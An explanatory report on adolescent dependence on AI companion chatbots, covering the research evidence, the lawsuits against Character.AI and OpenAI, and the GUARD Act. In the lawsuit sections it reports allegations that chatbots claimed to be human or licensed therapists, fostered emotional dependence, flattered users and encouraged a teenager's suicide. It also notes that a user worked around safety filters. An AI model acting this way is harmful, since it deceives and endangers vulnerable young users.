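Studies that survey teenagers only once repeatedly find that unhappy teenagers rely more on AI. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* found stronger dependence on AI among adolescents who reported emotional abuse, with anxiety accounting for a small part of the link. Chatbot use is unlikely to have caused the abuse, but the anxiety could have come before or after the dependence.

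The largest recent survey of adolescents has the same limitation. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 24,132 pupils in England, collected between February and May 2025. Pupils who were often lonely had about 1.6 times the odds of having used AI for mental health support, after the researchers accounted for factors such as depression, anxiety and bullying. Those who had harmed themselves also had higher odds.

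Longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, can show whether poor mental health or dependence on AI appears first. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes such evidence on adolescents as especially limited and cites one study from China. In that study, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worsening mental health. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors*, probably summarising the same study, adds that wanting to escape and wanting company helped explain the link.

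This is some evidence against the simple claim that chatbots make healthy teenagers ill. It is less informative about AI companions, because "AI dependence" can mean several things. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some scales may confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence, such as needing ChatGPT for homework. And even if a teenager was already depressed, using a companion can still lead to lost sleep and friendships.

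None of these studies gives the share of teenagers who are dependent, but the survey by McBain and colleagues gives a sense of scale for one kind of use. It found that 19.2% of respondents had ever asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. About a sixth of those did so at least weekly, or roughly 3% of all 12- to 21-year-olds, and about 1% of the age group asked daily or almost daily. Some of these regular users may be able to stop whenever they like, and the figures exclude any teenager who spends every night in a fantasy role-play but never asks for advice.

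### What teenagers say they gain

Teenagers who use chatbots for support mostly say it helps. In the posts that Berkane and colleagues collected, some credited a chatbot with easing their depression, and others valued having somebody to talk to at any hour. Romance and role-play also helped some users. In the larger study by Namvarpour and colleagues, one user came to understand their gender by trying out pronouns in a chat, and another practised romantic conversations with a chatbot before confessing their feelings to a crush.

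The surveys agree more than their main figures make it seem. In the American survey, McBain and colleagues found that 92% of those who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot considered it at least somewhat helpful, while 56% of the English pupils who had used AI for support called it helpful. But the American survey had no neutral answer, and most of the 92% chose "somewhat helpful". In England, 31% chose the neutral option and 13% found the support unhelpful. People can also feel helped without benefiting, and McBain and colleagues suggest that some of the approval may reflect flattery.

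Of the 662 English pupils who had used AI for support, all but 52 (92%) had also had some other kind of help. But nearly two-thirds of the 662 wanted more support than they were getting.

These benefits matter when a company or a government considers cutting teenagers off. In the study by Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, one minor wrote that they had used an app to manage their mental health and then lost access because of their age. Other posters accepted limits on sexual content but objected to losing comfort and creative writing too. The posts show that an abrupt cut-off has drawbacks, but they can't establish that the apps were good for the writers, who were defending something they liked.

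### The case for calling it addiction

Shen and colleagues make the fullest case for calling it addiction. They analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments from 14 forums in which people described their own addictive use of chatbots, and found symptoms in 197. Of those 197, 55% described salience, 32% conflict, 23% relapse, 19% withdrawal and 14% mood modification. They do not list tolerance, the remaining component of Griffiths' model.

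Shen and colleagues found three types of addiction. In the most common, escapist role-play (125 cases), people were absorbed in fictional worlds and characters. In the second, the pseudosocial companion (86 cases), they were attached to a chatbot as if it were a friend or partner. In the third, the epistemic rabbit hole (13 cases), they compulsively asked questions. The researchers trace all three to what they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users get exactly what they want from a chatbot with almost no effort. For example, a daydreamer who once had to imagine a scene with a favourite actor can now act it out with a chatbot that plays the actor.

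The eleventh edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11) already recognises gaming disorder, which involves impaired control over gaming, giving it increasing priority over other activities, and continuing despite harm, typically over 12 months. Some of the teenagers' posts describe all three features with a chatbot in place of a game. If these users have a similar condition, naming it could help them get treatment, and Shen and colleagues argue that leaving real problems undiagnosed also does harm.

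### The case against

No diagnostic manual recognises chatbot addiction, and researchers have not agreed on a definition. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, argue that the label requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and difficulty functioning. They found no robust evidence of these in research on ChatGPT and similar chatbots. They add that new technologies have often set off moral panics, and that a premature diagnosis could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation.

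Their objection is partly about measurement. Researchers had already developed at least four scales of ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on criteria for substance use disorders. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) similarly questions social media questionnaires, which also borrow criteria from substance use and reduce answers to a single score. A teenager who constantly thinks about a hobby and uses it to cheer up can score highly on such a scale without having a problem.

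Much teenage use looks like ordinary enthusiasm. Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* summarises a survey in which the most common reasons for using companions were entertainment (30%) and curiosity (28%), and 80% of users spent more time with real friends than with companions. Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports that about 93% of the young people in Gallup's international survey had at least one strong in-person friendship. Companions are therefore unlikely to have replaced friends for most teenagers, but these figures provide little information about the small number who are most attached.

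### Which side has the better evidence?

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues pointed to a lack of robust evidence in early 2025, before these studies of posts appeared, but that did not rule out that some people had a problem. Since then, teenagers and adults have described failed attempts to quit and serious disruption to their lives. It is reasonable to call this compulsive use, and to call it dependence when stopping also causes distress.

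But the posts don't establish a new disorder. No clinician examined the writers, and a single post rarely shows how long a problem lasted. Another condition, such as depression, might explain the behaviour better. Even Namvarpour and colleagues, who applied the addiction model to teenagers, preferred the term "overreliance".

No representative survey has asked teenagers about failed attempts to cut down on companions and followed them over time. Such a survey would have to be about as large as the English school survey. If 1% of teenagers had a serious problem, a sample of that size would include about 240 of them.

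## What have lawsuits over companion chatbots alleged and established?

Families and nine states have accused chatbot companies of building products that manipulate or endanger users, many of them children. None of the cases described here has ended in a verdict against a chatbot company. The most detailed ruling came in May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida allowed Megan Garcia to argue that Character.AI was a defectively designed product. The companies she sued then settled before a jury could decide her claims. Cases against social media companies have gone further, and some of their reasoning may apply to chatbots.

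| Case | Product | Main accusation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Character.AI | Defective design led to the suicide of a 14-year-old | Most claims survived a first challenge; settlement agreed in January 2026 |
| Suit over the death of Juliana Peralta | Character.AI | Sexual conversations preceded the suicide of a 13-year-old | Settlement agreed in January 2026 |
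| Raine v. OpenAI | ChatGPT | The chatbot encouraged the suicide of a 16-year-old | Undecided; OpenAI denies it |
| Suits by Florida and eight other states | ChatGPT | OpenAI misled the public about safety | Undecided; OpenAI defends its safeguards |
| KGM's suit against Meta and YouTube | Instagram, YouTube | Addictive design harmed a child | Jury found for KGM in March 2026; the companies dispute the verdict |

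### What Megan Garcia alleged

The *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarises Garcia's account, which the judge had to treat as true at that stage. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen, and to a character presented as a licensed therapist. Some of the conversations were sexual.

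Garcia says he was addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his bedroom, left a school basketball team and began paying for the premium version. As his schoolwork and mental health declined, his parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and blamed social media.

In an undated journal entry, Sewell wrote that he could not go a day without the Daenerys character, and that they both became depressed when apart. The character had asked him to stay faithful and ignore other women. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. He found it five days later and exchanged a few last messages with the character, which asked him to "come home". He died by suicide soon afterwards.

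The journal entry is better evidence of dependence than most of the Reddit posts by teenagers, because he wasn't writing for an audience or asking for advice. It describes distress at separation, and his belief that the character suffered too resembles the pull towards caregiving that De Freitas describes. The entry can't show how much the app contributed to his death, and the court never tested that question.

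### Is a chatbot a product?

Garcia relied mainly on product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective goods. Under strict product liability, someone hurt by a collapsing chair has to show that the chair was defective but not that the maker was careless. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, replied that product liability did not apply because its app was a service.

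Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products. They rejected claims that *Dungeons & Dragons* books or violent video games were defective because of the ideas in them. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product when a person struck by a Lyft driver sued, arguing that the app had distracted the driver. That claim was about how the app worked, not any opinion it expressed.

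Judge Anne Conway applied the same distinction to Character.AI. Garcia had complained about what the characters wrote, including remarks about suicide. She also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and used characters with human mannerisms. Conway ruled that Character.AI was a product as far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not as far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

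Separating design from expression works well for age checks, which a company can add without changing what the characters write. It also works for typing bubbles, another of Garcia's complaints. It works less well for characters that write "Uhm", stutter, or insist they are real people, because a company may have chosen those mannerisms, but they reach the user as words. The same problem would arise with a companion that begs the user not to leave, since a lawyer could describe the plea as either a retention feature or a line of dialogue. Conway listed human mannerisms among the design complaints without explaining how to separate them from expression.

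### What the May 2025 ruling decided

The defendants had asked Conway to dismiss the case. A judge deciding such a motion weighs no evidence and asks only whether the alleged facts, if true, would justify a remedy. Conway therefore did not decide whether Character.AI was defective, whether Sewell was addicted, or whether the app caused his death.

She let most of the claims continue:

- **Negligence:** Conway found no support for Garcia's argument that control over the app gave the company a duty like a hospital's towards its patients. But she accepted that releasing the app could have created a foreseeable risk that the company was in a position to control.
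- **Failure to warn:** Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers.
- **Deceptive trade practices:** Garcia alleged that characters insisted they were human and that some claimed to be licensed mental health professionals.
- **Unjust enrichment:** The company had received Sewell's subscription fees and personal data. Garcia alleged that it used the data to hold his attention and so collect more.

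Conway also let stand a claim that the company had broken a Florida law on simulated sexual activity, partly because neither side had argued the point in depth. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact for such a claim, and any outrageous conduct had been directed at Sewell, not at his mother.

Conway also kept Google in the case. Google argued that it neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Garcia alleged that the underlying model originated at Google, that Google's researchers had warned of the dangers of such models, and that the app could not have run without Google's computing services. Conway thought those allegations, if true, could make Google liable as a component maker and for aiding Character Technologies.

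All the defendants had also argued that the First Amendment barred the suit, but Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls this analysis cursory.

Other courts may find Conway's distinction between design and content persuasive, but a ruling by one trial judge doesn't bind them.

### How the case ended

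A court filing of 7 January 2026 disclosed a settlement between Garcia and Character.AI, its two founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) describes the agreement as "in principle". JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or show good cause to reopen it.

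The settlements also covered the case of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado. She died by suicide after sexually explicit conversations with Character.AI, according to eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits*. No court ruled on whether the app was to blame.

A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing even if it won. Miller (2026), in *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety*, contrasts the companies' decision to settle with that of social media companies, which were then weeks away from a trial. The settlement's main drawback for outsiders is that a trial could have revealed what Character.AI's teams measured and which versions of the model they rejected. Garcia has continued to make her case in public, and she gave written testimony to the Senate (Garcia, 2025).

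### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had been using ChatGPT, died by suicide that spring. They allege that ChatGPT coached him towards suicide and systematically isolated him from the people he loved, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They also accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o, the model behind the sycophancy episode of April 2025, despite concerns about flattery and safety.

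OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. In its response, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also said Adam had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safety filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

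His earlier suicidal thoughts matter, but they don't settle what caused the harm. Under California law, a defendant's conduct generally must be a substantial factor in causing the harm, and a harm can have several such factors. The 100 referrals are also ambiguous, because they show that ChatGPT often responded to danger as OpenAI would want, but also that signs of danger kept appearing as the conversations continued. Jurors would need to see what ChatGPT wrote between the referrals.

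Raine is now part of a larger group of cases. A California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), and Microsoft is also a defendant. The group had grown to 33 cases by December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

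OpenAI argues, as Character Technologies did, that its chatbot is a service. The families reply that OpenAI chose to design ChatGPT to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety, which made it a defective product. If OpenAI wins this argument, it will escape strict product liability, but the families have also sued for negligence, which applies to services as well. Treating ChatGPT as a service also carries other legal risks. The law firm Epstein Becker Green points to a suit in which the insurer Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, because someone used ChatGPT to conduct a legal case.

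A federal court may also rule on some of these questions. Daily Journal (2026) reported that in April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a separate suit over an adult user's suicide while the California cases continued. His decision was procedural and did not address whether ChatGPT was at fault.

### The suits by nine states

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states filed separately in their own courts, but share lawyers, and that large parts of their complaints are identical. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general.

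The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public, and parents in particular, by saying ChatGPT was safe when it gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and helped with or failed to discourage violence and suicide. As examples of false reassurance, they cite the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ and an unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

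As part of this argument, the states allege addictive design, citing ChatGPT's sycophancy and its imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users, raise engagement and build dependency. OpenAI has admitted that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o was sycophantic, but it has not admitted that it wanted anyone to become dependent. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues gives the states modest support on imitated emotion, but it studied only adults.

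Deception may be easier to prove than the families' claims. A state can usually win a consumer protection case by showing that a company misled people about something important, without proving that the product caused a particular death. But such a win would show little about whether ChatGPT makes people dependent.

The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). They sued two months after Meta settled similar claims about children's safety. Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) reports that Meta settled for $18 billion. OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. In the statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026),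 it also called for industry-wide policies.

### The Los Angeles verdict on social media design

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms to hook young users without concern for their wellbeing (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, 2026). The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM, said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation. It added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube (Law360, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026).

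IBTimes UK's *Meta and YouTube Found Liable in Social Media Addiction Trial* explains that the case centred on features such as autoplay and endlessly scrolling feeds. This matters for chatbots because KGM did not have to prove that a particular post had injured her. She persuaded jurors that the companies had been negligent in designing or running their platforms and had failed to warn her of the risks. The families suing OpenAI could try the same negligence argument even if a judge decides that ChatGPT is not a product.

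A jury's verdict does not bind other courts, and Google said it would appeal. Google also objected that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). The verdict's immediate effect is on settlement negotiations, because thousands of similar suits are pending and companies now know that a jury can accept the theory. Judges have also let the theory proceed in other cases. In July 2026, a federal judge rejected most of Meta's attempt to end a case in which states accused it of deliberately making its products addictive, as Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial* reports. Meta settled with the states the following month.

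Causation remains difficult to settle even after the verdict. Before the next Los Angeles trials, the two sides argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Companies in the chatbot cases will presumably also look for other explanations for the harm, as OpenAI has done in Raine.

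### How a chatbot differs from a feed

A social media company could remove autoplay without changing any video. Many of the features that keep people using companion chatbots can't be separated from the conversation in this way, because they consist of what the chatbot says. Companion companies can therefore argue more plausibly than social media companies that a claim about design is really a claim about speech. Notifications, daily rewards and relationship levels are more like autoplay and should be easier to challenge in court.

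In other respects, chatbot companies are in a weaker position than social media companies. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, which is most of what appears in a social media feed. A chatbot's replies come from the company's own model. Character.AI can partly answer this point because users create many of its characters, but Garcia alleged that even those characters relied mainly on the company's programming and training data.

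Chat logs also provide unusually specific evidence. A lawyer has to reconstruct years of scrolling past other people's posts to show what a feed did to a teenager, whereas a chatbot's log contains every message between the chatbot and the teenager, in order. The logs can help either side in a lawsuit, and OpenAI relies on a "full reading" of Adam Raine's chat history. But lawyers would also need the company's training targets and test results to show why a model wrote what it did.

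### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can demand this sort of information. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots work. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, develop and approve characters, test for harm before and after release, and enforce age limits.

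The commission issued the orders under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so they are not evidence of wrongdoing. The companies' answers can stay confidential until the commission publishes a report or brings a case. The commission sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on companions would appear in mid-2029. None of the court decisions described here relied on anything from the inquiry.

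### What companies changed, and whether it works

Character.AI made the most drastic change by ending open-ended chat for under-18s. It announced the decision in October 2025, initially limited minors to two hours of chat a day, and cut off their access in late November. They could still use other parts of the app, such as tools for making stories and videos. A judge had already allowed Garcia's case to proceed and other families had sued, so legal pressure was probably one reason for the change.

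OpenAI still allows teenagers to use ChatGPT but has added restrictions. In September 2025, a month after the Raines sued, it introduced parental controls. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off features such as voice and memory, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of serious distress. In January 2026, OpenAI began predicting from account activity whether a user is under 18 and applying stricter settings if so. In August, it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has further safeguards.

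Parental controls are optional, so they can miss a child whose parents aren't worried enough to set them up. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese father, is suing OpenAI over the suicide of his 15-year-old son Mathias in April 2026, seven months after the controls first appeared. He alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticised death. "We were not worried," he said of the family's attitude to the chatbot, according to Focal News. OpenAI's responsibility is still undecided.

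Age prediction doesn't depend on a parent taking action, but it can mistake minors for adults and adults for minors. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and the system correctly identifies 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of adults. It would miss 10 minors and restrict 45 adults, so a third of the restricted accounts would belong to adults. A more cautious system would catch more minors but also restrict more adults.

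Little public evidence shows whether any of these measures reduces dependence or harm. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states allege some of ChatGPT's guardrails are easy to get around, but OpenAI has yet to respond to that allegation in court. A fall in one company's teenage users could mean that they moved to a similar site, as some did when Character.AI tightened its filters. OpenAI could learn more from an A/B test that gave a safeguard to some teenage accounts before others and compared late-night use and signs of distress in the two groups.

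## What would the GUARD Act's ban on companions for minors do?

The GUARD Act would bar everyone under 18 from using AI companions and require adults to prove their age before using one. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amended version by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April 2026. The ban clearly covers apps built around a character, such as Replika and Character.AI. It is much less clear whether it covers ChatGPT, which far more teenagers use.

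### The parents' hearing

On 16 September 2025, three parents testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's crime subcommittee, chaired by Missouri Republican Josh Hawley. The official record is *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine described the deaths of their sons. A Texas mother, testifying as Jane Doe, said her teenage son had panic attacks, lost 20 pounds and began cutting himself after he downloaded Character.AI in 2023. He was living in a residential treatment centre by the time she testified.

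Doe had set screen-time limits and parental controls, and her son had no social media accounts. Hawley took her story as evidence against telling parents to solve the problem themselves. One family's experience can't show how often parental controls fail, but stories like hers probably help explain why Hawley's bill makes no exception for children whose parents consent.

Raine testified that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times to his son Adam, six times as often as Adam had. That number is hard to interpret, because it could include messages telling Adam to seek help. Nobody from the companies was there to dispute it, though Senator Josh Hawley said he had invited executives, including Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), from Hawley's office, says that two days later he demanded documents from Character.AI,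 Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap.

When Senator Katie Britt asked each witness for the one change that would help most, two gave answers close to what the GUARD Act became. Garcia wanted proper age verification to keep under-18s off chatbots, and Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media asked for "robust age assurance and no AI companions for minors".

The bill leaves other requests unmet. Doe wanted companies to test products for safety before release, which the bill does not require. The ban covers only minors, but Raine said he wouldn't want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old the way ChatGPT had talked to his son. Hawley closed the hearing by calling for victims to be able to sue, which he called "the reform we ought to start with". The GUARD Act gives families no new right to sue, though Hawley had introduced separate legislation for that.

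### From introduction to committee vote

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the bill with four other senators on 28 October 2025 as S. 3062. At the launch, Hawley said that no companion should be "targeted at children who are younger than 18", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. The bill goes further and would also require apps aimed at adults to keep minors out.

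At the markup, the committee approved Hawley's substitute, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026). Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, voted for it but still had "questions and concerns" about data privacy, according to Roll Call's *Ban on kids’ companion chatbots advanced by Senate committee*. The committee reported the bill to the full Senate on 11 May.

The table compares the original bill, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), with the reported version, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026).

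| Provision | Introduced, October 2025 | Reported, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a chatbot an AI companion | Human-like replies, and a design that encourages simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy | Simulating a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, plus at least one of three behaviours |
| Whose age companies must verify | Users of any chatbot | Users of AI companions |
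| Reminder that the chatbot is not human | At the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |
| Offence on sexual content | Covers chatbots that risk drawing minors into sexually explicit conduct | Covers chatbots that actually engage minors in it or describe it to them erotically |
| Offence on self-harm and violence | Covers encouragement, promotion or coercion, whatever the user's age | Covers soliciting, inducing or coercing minors |
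| Maximum penalty | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Special subpoena power for the US Attorney General | Yes | No |

### What counts as an AI companion?

To be an AI companion under the bill, a product must first be a chatbot, meaning that it generates replies not fully determined in advance and lets users type or say whatever they like. The bill exempts tools that cannot discuss topics outside a narrow purpose and give only "contextualized replies", a phrase it does not define.

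The chatbot must also behave in a way that "simulates a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction with the user". While doing so, it must meet at least one of these conditions:

- It persistently expresses affection for the user or attachment to them.
- It engages in interactions that involve emotional disclosures from the user.
- It has a lasting identity, persona or character and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a "social entity".

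The ban's scope depends largely on whether "sustained" applies to emotional interaction as well as to "interpersonal relationship". If it does, a chatbot has to keep up an emotional interaction over time before it counts as a companion. If not, one emotional conversation might be enough, and the bill would cover much more than companions in the ordinary sense.

The definition in the reported bill is generally narrower than the one in the introduced bill, but it is wider in that it depends on how a chatbot behaves rather than on what the company designed it to encourage. A company could no longer defend itself by showing that it never meant to build a chatbot that acts like a friend. This change makes sense because training can make a chatbot affectionate without anyone intending it.

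### Four products under the definition

Suppose a 15-year-old role-plays every night with a vampire prince on Character.AI. The prince is a lasting fictional character that refers to their past quarrels and says it missed her. It easily meets the Act's definition of an AI companion, so the company would have to stop her from using it.

It is less clear whether the ban would cover a character who teaches, such as a Marie Curie chatbot that explains radioactivity and asks how a student's exams went. Hawley said at the markup that the bill would not affect schools' educational use of chatbots, but Amelia Vance of the Public Interest Privacy Center told K-12 Dive that tutors with personas could fall into a "gray area". Washington state's and Oregon's companion laws include exemptions for educational tools, but the GUARD Act does not. A tutor sold only to school districts might fall outside the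 ban because the bill covers chatbots that companies make "publicly available to end consumers", but the same tutor in an app store would not have that defence.

**A general-purpose chatbot that a student confides in.** A boy who uses ChatGPT for chemistry writes one night that his parents are separating and he can't sleep. ChatGPT says it is sorry, asks how long this has been going on and suggests talking to a school counsellor. The exchange involves an emotional disclosure, but it is debatable whether ChatGPT also simulates an emotional interaction or just gives considerate advice. The case for calling it a companion would be stronger if it returned to the subject every evening and told him it would always be there.

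The definition applies to whole chatbots rather than individual conversations, so if ChatGPT counts as a companion because of what it writes at midnight, the boy loses the chemistry help too. OpenAI could avoid this by giving minors a separate version that does not simulate emotional interaction, though the bill does not specify when two versions of a product count as separate chatbots. Such a version might respond to distress with little more than a helpline number. That would reduce the risk of attachment, but a teenager who has told nobody else about their distress could get less help.

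This is the most important uncertainty in the bill. Garcia's and Doe's sons used Character.AI, which has already barred minors from open-ended chat, but Adam Raine used ChatGPT. His father quoted it as telling Adam that it was "still your friend". If ChatGPT wrote such messages persistently, it would meet the condition about affection. A court could reasonably find that a chatbot that never went beyond polite sympathy did not meet it.

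**A character in a video game.** An innkeeper who recites a script is outside the bill because the game's writers determined every line. If a language model generates his replies, he may be a chatbot, but he does not simulate a relationship if he only sells potions. A travelling companion who jokes with the player for 40 hours, remembers old battles and eventually falls in love is much closer to the vampire prince. The game's publisher might argue that the character qualifies for the narrow-purpose exemption because it can discuss only the game world. It isn't clear whether a whole imaginary world is a narrow purpose, particularly if the character will also listen to a player's troubles at school.

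An airline's customer-service bot that can discuss only flights and baggage is probably exempt from the whole bill. But many companies build such bots on general language models, and a bot that will also write a birthday poem may lose the exemption. The airline would then have to add the disclosures that the bill requires of every chatbot. The bot would still probably not be a companion, because even if it apologises to a passenger who is upset about missing a funeral, a single apology only weakly simulates a relationship.

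### Accounts, age checks and the ban

The bill would take effect 180 days after becoming law. On that day, companies would have to freeze every existing AI companion account and restore only those whose users proved they were adults. New users would have to create an account and prove their age when doing so. Companies would have to bar anyone the check identified as a minor from all of their companions.

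Companies would have to verify a user's age with more than a birth date the user enters. They could accept a government identity document, or age information from a bank, a phone's operating system or an app store if that information came from verified identification. They could also use any "commercially reasonable" method that can determine whether a user is an adult. OpenAI's system for predicting age from account activity might qualify, but the bill requires "reasonable certainty" and does not specify how many mistakes are acceptable.

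Companies could hire outside firms to do the age checks, though not firms with close ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. They would have to collect as little data as possible, encrypt it when sending it, and never sell it. Critics doubt that these safeguards would be enough.

The freeze could be abrupt for dependent users. Character.AI cut minors' hours before removing them, but the GUARD Act doesn't require companies to taper use, warn users or let them save their conversations. The 180 days would give companies time to do all three. Someone who had talked to the same character every night for two years could lose access to it overnight, and so could an adult without acceptable proof of age, at least until they found some.

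The checks would also miss some minors. A company could not treat a child as an adult just because the child shared a device or internet connection with one, but a teenager who borrowed a parent's verified account would probably get through. Others might move to small or foreign apps that ignore the law.

### Would every chatbot have to check ages?

In the reported version of the bill, the requirements for accounts, account freezing and age checks apply only to AI companions. The introduced bill required age checks for all chatbots, and reports on the bill often describe it that way. K-12 Dive wrote after the vote that the bill would require age verification "for all users to interact with AI chatbots", and Roll Call wrote that chatbot providers would have to verify users' ages.

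The mistake is easy to make because the bill's official description, which the substitute did not change, still refers to requiring "artificial intelligence chatbots to implement age verification measures". Roll Call also reported the old $100,000 penalty and the 30-minute reminders that the substitute had removed.

The Record reported that users would have to prove their age with identification, biometric data or financial data every time they talked to a companion. NetChoice's *Senate Judiciary Should Oppose Digital ID Mandate for Chatbots* made a similar claim on the day of the vote. The bill requires companies to repeat the age check "periodically" and sets no interval. Checking at every use would meet that requirement, but checking once a year might too.

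The claim about all chatbots could still be right for many people in practice. If ChatGPT and its main competitors count as companions, their adult users will also have to prove their age.

### What every chatbot would have to disclose

The bill's disclosure rules cover all chatbots and users of any age. A chatbot would have to make clear at the start of each conversation that it is an AI system and not a human. Companies would also have to program it not to claim to be human when a user asks. This would forbid the kind of false claim that Garcia alleged in her lawsuit.

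Chatbots could not present themselves as licensed therapists, doctors, lawyers or other professionals. At the start of each conversation, and again at "reasonably regular intervals", they would also have to tell users that they do not offer professional help with health, legal, money or psychological problems, and advise them to see someone licensed for that. The amendments kept this rule, so users would still see reminders during long conversations, but about professional advice rather than whether the chatbot is human.

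Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association had asked senators for frequent reminders, especially for young people, that AI is not human. Removing the 30-minute reminder goes against that advice, though reminders would probably do little for users who are attached to a companion they already know is artificial.

### The two criminal offences

The bill would create two federal crimes, each punishable by a fine of up to $250,000 per offence but not by prison. Both would cover all chatbots, not only companions. For either crime, prosecutors would have to prove that the company made the chatbot publicly available while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, what it did to minors.

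One offence concerns chatbots that engage minors in sexually explicit conduct, or describe or simulate it to them erotically. It also covers making certain erotic material available to them. The word "erotically" helps to protect a chatbot that answers a 14-year-old's questions about contraception. The bill as introduced would have punished companies for designing or releasing a chatbot that "poses a risk" of drawing minors into sexually explicit conduct. Almost any general language model poses some risk of that, so the original offence could have covered nearly the whole industry.

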